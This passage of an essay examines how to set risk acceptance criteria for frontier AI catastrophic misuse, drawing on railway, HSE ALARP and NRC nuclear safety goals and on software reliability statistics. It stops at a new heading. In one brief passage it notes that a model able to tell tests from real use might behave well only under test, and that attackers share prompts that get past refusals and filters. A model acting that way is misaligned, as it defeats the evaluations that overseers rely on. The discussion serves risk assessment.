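# Risk acceptance criteria for catastrophes whose probability cannot be estimated

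## What a risk acceptance criterion is

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that states when someone may take a risk. Railway engineers, chemical companies and nuclear regulators have used such rules for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) now need them for a decision they face before every release. Tests suggest that a trained model could help someone carry out a biological attack or some other act of mass harm. The developer has added safeguards, so the model refuses certain requests and filters screen its answers. Nobody can reliably measure the risk that remains, but the developer (or a regulator) still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

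### Risk and residual risk

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. It defines a risk as the likelihood that the hazard does cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. The European Commission's railway safety rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, define risk in nearly the same way, as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents combined with the severity of the harm. On these definitions, a model that contains extensive information about pathogens is a hazard. How large a risk it poses depends on who can use it, what they intend, and what other obstacles they face, such as a lack of laboratory skill.

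Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety-critical industries have a "risk owner" who is responsible for the residual risk and must either accept it or put more resources into reducing it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, finds the method imperfect, and adds a second kind of safety training. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of the original training, a greater tendency to flatter users.

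The acceptance criterion is what the owner compares the residual risk with. Under the European Commission's rail rules, a risk that meets its criterion is low enough that no immediate action is needed to reduce it further. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* quotes a Norwegian standard that requires organisations to set their criteria before they analyse the risk. Otherwise, they could pick a limit just above their estimate.

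### The five parts of a criterion

A complete criterion specifies the quantity it limits, the limit itself, the scope and period, what counts as evidence, and what happens if a system exceeds the limit. Two existing rules illustrate these parts, one for electronic equipment in the European Commission's rail regulation and the other from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how the British regulator makes decisions.

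| Part | Railway electronics | Major industrial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How often a function fails, where that failure alone could cause an accident with multiple deaths | How often a single accident kills 50 people or more |
| Limit | One failure per billion operating hours | One such accident per 5,000 years |
| Scope and period | Electrical, electronic and programmable systems, per operating hour; never the railway as a whole | One major activity, such as a chemical site under one company's control, per year |
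| Evidence | A demonstrated failure rate, quality controls against design faults, a record of the conditions of use, and an independent assessment | An estimate of the frequency |
| If the system exceeds the limit | The company must add safety measures until the risk is acceptable | The activity must change or end, barring exceptional reasons |

Both limits are numbers, but the rules differ a lot in how much someone must do to show compliance. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a railway supplier can't show that it meets the limit by running a single device for long enough. A failure rate based on counting worn-out components also misses mistakes in specifications or software, which cause a failure every time certain inputs occur together. The rail rules therefore also require quality processes strict enough to match the numerical target. Dangerous answers from an AI model look more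 like the failures caused by such mistakes, because they recur whenever someone finds the right prompt.

HSE's rule has much less in the evidence row, and HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense. An experienced inspectorate can work with such a rule, but it would be a weak basis for an outsider trying to check a company's claim.

### Three ways to state the limit for AI

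Limits for frontier AI mostly take one of three forms. The figures in these examples are only illustrations.

- A probability target: "The chance that someone uses this model to kill more than 1,000 people must stay below one in 10,000 per year."
- A capability threshold: "If the model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen, the company will not release it without the following safeguards."
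- An elicited probability: "The company may release the model only if a panel of specialists, questioned under a set procedure, puts the chance of such an attack below one in 10,000 per year."

A probability target is a numerical risk threshold, or a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example with the numbers left open, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They regard such limits as more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much, though a limit is only as useful as the risk estimate it is compared with.

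The target and the elicited probability in the examples limit the same quantity at the same level, but only the second specifies its source of evidence. That source is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them.

A capability threshold limits the abilities of the model. It is a surrogate criterion, a limit that is easier to measure and stands in for the limit on harm itself. Workplace chemistry has long relied on surrogates. Ideally, regulators would base the limit on a toxic vapour on the probability of disease at each level of exposure, but HSE explains that the data and the understanding of the biology are often too limited for this. For many substances, regulators instead look for the highest exposure with no observed ill effect, apply an uncertainty factor, and set a limit on the concentration in the air. An inspector can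 measure that concentration, but the measurement doesn't show whether the limit keeps disease rare enough.

For AI, the corresponding gap is between a test score and actual deaths. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when an AI model helps them, covers part of this gap. A risk model is meant to cover the rest by mapping the steps from hazard to harm and giving each a likelihood.

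Compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, serve a different purpose. They identify models that deserve a closer look, but don't specify what risk would be acceptable in those models. Training computation is easy to measure, and more of it has tended to bring more capability. But *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) acknowledges that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and that some large models have only benign abilities. The Forum considers compute thresholds "at best" an initial filter.

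### "As low as reasonably practicable", "at least as good", and marginal risk

Several older rules manage without a fixed limit, or combine one with a further duty. The best known is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 English judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal put the risk on one scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. The owner may omit a safety measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If *C* is the cost of a measure and *B* the money value of the risk it removes, the company must adopt the measure unless

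*C* > *d* × *B*,

where *d* is a disproportion factor greater than 1. Haugen and Rausand give a factor of 10 for risks close to the upper limit, so a measure that removes £1 million of expected harm would be obligatory up to a cost of £10 million. HSE itself insists that no simple formula exists, and that the permitted disproportion grows with the size of the risk.

ALARP normally applies to risks between two boundaries. HSE treats risks above the upper boundary as unacceptable almost regardless of their benefits, and risks below the lower one as broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, the boundaries are a one in 10,000 and a one in a million chance of death per year. HSE calls the risks in between "tolerable", which is weaker than acceptable. It means that society is willing to live with the risk for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control. HSE is revising its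 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said in June 2025 that it does not intend to change the principles of this framework.

A developer can't do the ALARP weighing for a catastrophe of unknown probability, because it requires a value for *B*, which depends on that probability. HSE's own illustration leaves the probability out. HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. That's right if the explosion would otherwise happen, but if its chance were one in a million, the same money would avert 0.00015 expected deaths, at about £6.7 billion per life. In practice, inspectors mostly avoid the calculation by comparing a company's precautions with recognised good practice. HSE notes that there may be no such practice for a new technology, in which case risk and sacrifice have to be compared after all. Signatories to the European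 Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, similarly recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

French transport engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. Haugen and Rausand point out that "globally" allows one particular risk to be higher if the total is no worse. For such comparisons, the European Commission accepts a reference system only if it has proved acceptably safe in use, has similar functions, and runs under similar conditions.

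AI developers make a looser comparison when they appeal to marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find several kinds of baseline in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The last two change as new models are released. If each release may add 10 percent to the risk of the model before it, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times the starting level without any developer breaking the rule. A German transport criterion avoids at least this problem by using a fixed baseline. It sets the background death rate from technology at 20 per 100,000 people per year and allows a new system to add at most 1 per 100,000.

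European railway companies may show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. They need the estimate only for hazards that the other two methods don't cover. Frontier AI developers seem to be left with the explicit estimate, which is the hardest of the three to produce. No code of practice has a long record of controlling catastrophic misuse. An earlier model is a poor reference system for a new one, because it lacks some of the new model's abilities and few people would call it proven in use against such misuse.

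### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models come to the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

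The commitments are firmest on the last of the five parts of a criterion. A company may continue to develop and deploy a model that reaches a threshold only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below that threshold, and in the extreme case it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The company chooses the quantity and the limit, and may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. On evidence, the commitments state only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They don't specify who should be able to assess this, and the condition for proceeding depends on the company's own assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty telling whether the companies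 kept them.

### How much is acceptable, and how much there is

Answering "Is this model safe enough?" requires an estimate of how much risk there is and a value judgement about how much is acceptable. Two people can agree that a release carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead, and better testing won't resolve their dispute. Köhler and Høj's *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria* makes the related point that accepting a risk is a choice among alternatives, so it also depends on what else one could do.

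HSE's limit of one in 5,000, for example, rests on such a value judgement, which elected politicians made in public. HSE derived the limit from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Analysts estimated the risk to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and once improvements had been made, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

Capability thresholds tend to combine two questions, how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards once its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It might believe that releasing such a model without those safeguards carries a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and tolerate at most one in 10,000. Or it might estimate the chance at one in 100,000 and tolerate at most one in a million. The published threshold would be the same in both cases,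 so a critic who thinks it too lax cannot tell whether to dispute the company's risk estimate or the level of risk it tolerates.

Even mature industries disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Norwegian petroleum operators must formulate their own criteria, which *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) opposes, as its title indicates. Denmark's rail regulator, Trafikstyrelsen, reads the European rules as requiring the railway company to set an acceptance level but letting it choose which one (ALARP, GAMAB or another). Having an outside authority set the limit would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, because a company that wants to release a system would still have a reason to arrive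 at a low estimate of its risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and recommends thresholds that external actors can verify.

A developer can present its estimate in a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has to address epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Sometimes the evidence supports only an imprecise probability, which has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. The usual protection is a safety margin, which allows for error by leaving a gap between the measured level and the limit. The EU code requires a margin to cover, for example, tests that don't reveal a model's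 full abilities, users who get around the safeguards, and models that improve after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out.

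## Why some catastrophic probabilities cannot be estimated

Small probabilities aren't always hard to estimate. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) repeat the observation that nobody could run a lottery without getting odds below one in a million right. A lottery organiser knows how the draw works and can list every possible outcome, and the draw works the same way each week. Someone estimating the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe lacks these advantages and faces four obstacles:

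- There is no record of events to count. Analysts can count car crashes, but not AI-assisted pandemics.
- Specialists disagree about the right model. Some people feared that particle colliders could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists' models gave widely divergent predictions about its stability and electric charge.
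- Some scenarios are on nobody's list. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out what lithium-7 would contribute.
- The hazard changes or adapts while people study it. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, existing methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and cannot represent rapid changes in AI capability.

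Longer observation can fill in a missing record, but it helps much less when nobody has imagined the scenario or when the hazard has changed since observations began.

### What an accident-free record shows

Suppose that every trial of a system has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with a rate of *p* would have passed them all at most 5% of the time:

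(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a system meets a limit of one in 10,000 per year requires about 30,000 accident-free system-years. For a limit of one in a billion per hour, it requires 3 billion accident-free hours, or about 342,000 years on a single device.

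A manufacturer can spread those hours over thousands of identical devices. That doesn't work for a limit on the yearly chance that anyone uses a particular AI model for mass murder, because each year is one trial however many people use the model. At 95% confidence, one year without such an attack rules out only a yearly chance above 95%, and ten such years rule out only a chance above 26%.

Aviation regulators have good reason to ask for catastrophic failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. But it is difficult to show that software meets this requirement.

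In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to observe rare software failures through testing. A program's faults are present from the start, but failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

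Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to use a statistical model to extrapolate the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. For one program, such a model implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing can easily miss joint failures in a more reliable system. If they occur once every 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none.

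AI developers who stack safeguards face the same difficulty. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, the combination lets through one in a million only if the two fail independently. A disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

Fast testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI developers can likewise run huge numbers of automated prompts. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible, but warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and scoring can be trusted. AI testing has a further limit,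 because automated prompts can measure how often a model refuses but not how often someone who gets an answer goes on to kill thousands of people.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper takes a Bayesian approach, in which a probability expresses an observer's belief and changes with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, after *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

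*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So the observer should expect an even chance of another failure-free period as long as the first, and only a 1 in 11 chance of one ten times as long. A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If an organisation's last ten products all met a requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next will meet it is 11/12. The chance that it won't is about 8%, which is far higher than one in a billion.

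The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini stress in their 2011 article that they never proposed a universal limit. British nuclear guidelines nevertheless set one for their own purposes, barring analysts from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, it had to come from something other than the software.

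### What prior evidence can add

Engineers can certify aircraft without testing each one for 342,000 years because they start with reasons to think that the design is sound. Strigini and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference to count such reasons as evidence without exaggerating them. The assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

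Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The American fatality rate for human drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the 3/*p* rule, self-driving cars would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that they are at least as safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that 69 million would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

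In the worst case, all of the assessor's remaining doubt falls on cars that barely miss the limit, because these are the hardest to detect. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% then means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1:9 and needs evidence that multiplies them by 171 to reach 95%. That takes 476 million clean miles, far more than the 3/*p* rule requires. No amount of clean driving can support a limit stricter than the one the prior belief covers.

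*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a similar result for aircraft software. With 95% prior confidence that a system has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Regulators can also let a new aircraft type enter service in small numbers and extend their confidence as flights accumulate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to obtain conservative limits without assuming that tests are independent.

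The argument therefore depends on justifying the prior belief. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe two ways to do this. A company might have made a series of similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of faults, or its checks might catch a known, high percentage of faults. Both are open to doubt because a product that has run well for years may still contain a fault that nobody has triggered. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't yet prove a machine-learning design correct, and suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and can be verified by conventional means.

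Conservative Bayesian inference needs a prior, and a frontier AI developer has very little evidence to support one. Nobody has near-complete understanding of a large language model, and no series of earlier models has proved free of dangerous answers. The filters around a model could serve as the simple safety subsystem, but they are often learned models themselves. The method is good, but I don't expect it to show that a model meets a one in 10,000 target for catastrophic misuse until someone can supply the prior.

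### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Where testing can't reach a target, an analyst can still calculate a probability from theory. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation yields the chance of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

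Suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe in a report is one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid but still gives it a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks the chance of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's overall estimate. That estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

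Safety engineers have reached the same conclusion about certified systems. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the formula to a claim about failures per demand, and *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) applies it to a newly certified airliner. The inputs in all three cases are illustrative.

| Example | Chance of harm if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of harm if it is flawed | Overall chance |
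|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues: scientific report | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Bishop and colleagues: critical system, per demand | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Strigini: new airliner, per flight | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Making the original claim a thousand times stricter would barely change the last column. A physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) observes that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger.

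Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The safety case for an earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument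 doesn't necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

A flaw in the argument for a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. A second, independent argument can still support a safety claim if the first fails. In the Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis, physicists argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, similarly find that evidence for even a modest fallback claim can improve the limit that an assessor can defend early in a system's life.

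The formula also matters at the less extreme probabilities in AI proposals. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year, the limit is one in 10,000, and a reviewer sees a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. The model meets the limit only if the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is below about one in 550. If that chance were one in 50, the overall risk would be about ten times the limit. It is hard to see what evidence a reviewer could use to judge which of those two figures is closer to the truth.

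### What is different about AI

Software engineers worry about new versions of a program because a fix can introduce a new fault, and successive AI models differ by much more than a fix. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles a new version of a car needs when the original already has a clean record. If the original has covered 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no more dangerous, the replacement needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original's total. A developer who releases a more capable model would struggle to justify even 80% confidence that it is no more dangerous, since the added capability is often the reason for concern.

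Attackers also adapt by searching for prompts that produce dangerous answers, and they can share what works. The 3/*p* rule assumes that *p* stays constant, which is reasonable when the inputs come from weather or traffic. With attackers, a model's failure rate against last month's attacks may poorly predict its failure rate against next month's.

Test results also carry over to real use only under certain conditions. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* gives two: testers must recognise every failure, and each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. Testing might meet neither condition if a model can distinguish a test from real use, because the model might behave well only during the test. Testers could easily miss this because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, large language models have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that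 hide their errors.

Analysts of nuclear plants and aircraft can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments, and that the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of key parameters remain in dispute. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A scenario missing from the list contributes nothing to the calculated risk, so an incomplete analysis can make a system look safer than it is.

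### Whether a degree of belief is enough

In the Bayesian sense, a probability is always available, because it expresses someone's degree of belief. Littlewood and Strigini defend probability as the natural way to express doubt, and see it as a benefit when the calculation shows how little confidence anyone should have in a system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) goes further and argues that decision-makers who cannot avoid a choice have no alternative to imprecise, contested probabilities. Delaying a release is also a choice that has drawbacks.

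A probability that someone can state may still be too uncertain to support the decision that depends on it. One useful test is whether the decision would change within the range of probabilities that informed people could reasonably hold. If every plausible estimate of the chance that a release causes a catastrophe is above one in 100, a limit of one in 10,000 rules out the release without a more precise figure. Rough estimates can also justify cheap precautions. They are much less useful for certifying that a risk is just below a strict limit, because an error of a factor of ten can change the decision.

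Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Nobody gets such practice with AI catastrophes. Combining several experts' opinions may cancel some individual errors, and stating lower and upper bounds shows the uncertainty, but neither gives the experts the feedback they lack.

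An outsider has even more difficulty judging the risk. Suppose a company sincerely believes that its model's yearly risk of catastrophe is one in 50,000, and a critic just as sincerely believes it is one in 2,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the company would release the model and the critic would not. They can examine each other's reasons, but the model's safety record won't settle the disagreement, because ruling out the critic's figure with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 years without a catastrophe.

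## Numerical probability targets

Until the 1980s, American nuclear regulation had no numerical target for accidents. The law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s history of its policy, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the country's standard reactors until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical goals. The committee knew that the estimates would be uncertain and that engineering judgement would settle many cases, but it wanted a standard to guide that judgement. The NRC published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted its final policy in 1986.

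### From a safety goal to a number

The policy's qualitative goals are that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and that the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two health objectives define "significant" numerically. For people within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

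The 0.1% figure is a value judgement. The NRC reasoned that people living near a plant with so little added risk would have no special reason for concern, and it said that a somewhat higher risk wouldn't necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, shows the arithmetic. The NRC has traditionally put an American's risk of accidental death at 5 in 10,000 per year, so the limit on prompt deaths is

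0.001 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 2 million per year. The same calculation for cancer, starting from 2 deaths per 1,000 people per year, gives one in 500,000.

A limit defined as a share of existing risk rises and falls with that risk. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its figure to match, the increase in overdoses would raise the risk that reactors are allowed to impose on people living nearby. White doubts that overdoses belong in the baseline. An average also hides differences between groups. Asian and Pacific Islander Americans die of cancer at about two-thirds of the national rate, so a limit set at 0.1% of the national rate would be about 0.16% of theirs.

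### Why regulators compare plants with surrogates

To compare a plant with the health objectives, an analyst has to estimate how often the reactor will fail, how much radioactive material will escape, where the wind will carry it, how many people will leave in time, and how the dose will affect the rest. The advisory committee told the NRC in 1996 that relying only on the health objectives was impractical in routine work on individual plants. Regulators mostly use two surrogate criteria for earlier events in this chain instead.

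| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average individual living within a mile | 1 in 2 million per year |

NRC staff derived the release limit from the health objective. A neighbour's yearly risk is the frequency of large early releases multiplied by the chance that such a release kills that person. A detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia put this chance at about 3% for a very severe release, which gives

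(5 × 10⁻⁷) / 0.03 = 1.67 × 10⁻⁵.

The staff rounded this down to 1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that every large early release is as deadly as that one, which accounted for only 8% of the risk of prompt death at Surry. All the releases in the study together give a neighbour a risk of about 1.6 in 100 million per year, roughly one-thirtieth of the health objective. White calls the surrogate extremely conservative and notes that data from another plant would give a different limit.

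The core damage limit has a different origin. The advisory committee proposed a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year in 1980. It thought that earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it hard to demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, so it added a separate limit on the chance that a melted core leads to a large release, which it later set at one in ten. Together, the two limits imply at most one large release per 100,000 reactor-years. If each release gives a neighbour a 3% chance of death, the neighbour's risk is 3 in 10 million per reactor-year, which is within the health objective. This result rests on several estimates of larger probabilities, so nobody has to defend a single estimate of one in a million or less. The multiplication is valid only if the one-in-ten figure holds for the accidents that damage the core, including earthquakes that might also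 damage the containment.

One surrogate that failed was the 1986 policy's suggested limit of one in a million per reactor-year on the chance of a "large release", a term the policy didn't define. NRC staff spent years on a definition and concluded in 1993 that any version would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC then abandoned the effort. Its advisers had warned that a surrogate should not be so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. The staff could detect this problem only because they could compare the surrogate with a limit on harm. AI developers who publish a capability threshold but no limit on harm can't make the same check.

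The surrogates also depend on the technology, since they assume a large water-cooled reactor. When NRC staff drafted Part 53, the rules for newer designs, they proposed making the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. The commissioners rejected this, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the provision on health objectives changed in the final version. Applicants now propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*. This makes their situation a little more like that of AI companies, though nuclear applicants still have to convince a regulator before they can operate.

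The numbers also do not determine whether a conventional reactor gets a licence. In 1990 the NRC decided that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An operator must comply with detailed engineering regulations, and the NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. It also uses the surrogates when an owner wants to modify a plant. If the plant exceeds either one, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that do not increase the relevant frequency.

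The policy's 1983 trial version left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the NRC saw "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". This exclusion is probably the most important difference from AI, where a target for misuse would apply mainly to deliberate acts.

### How fault trees and event trees produce an estimate

Observing how often a reactor core melts would take 10,000 years, so analysts break the accident into smaller events whose probabilities they can estimate, often from equipment records, and then combine those probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system.

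An event tree starts with something that goes wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. A fault tree traces one of those failures back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, using AND gates where all the faults must occur and OR gates where any one is enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators. Each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Contaminated fuel could also disable both at once, with a probability of 0.0006. The fault tree therefore puts the chance of having no emergency power at about 0.001. If operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of five, the event tree gives a core damage frequency of

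0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 per year. The analyst repeats this for every other sequence and adds up the results.

Contaminated fuel accounts for 60% of this estimate, although an analyst would probably have much less data on it than on ordinary generator faults. A reviewer who thinks contamination is twice as likely can change that one number, which raises the total from 10 to 16 in a million. Outsiders can therefore dispute individual parts of the estimate if the company discloses the tree and the data behind it.

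### British tolerability bands and the frequency-fatality curve

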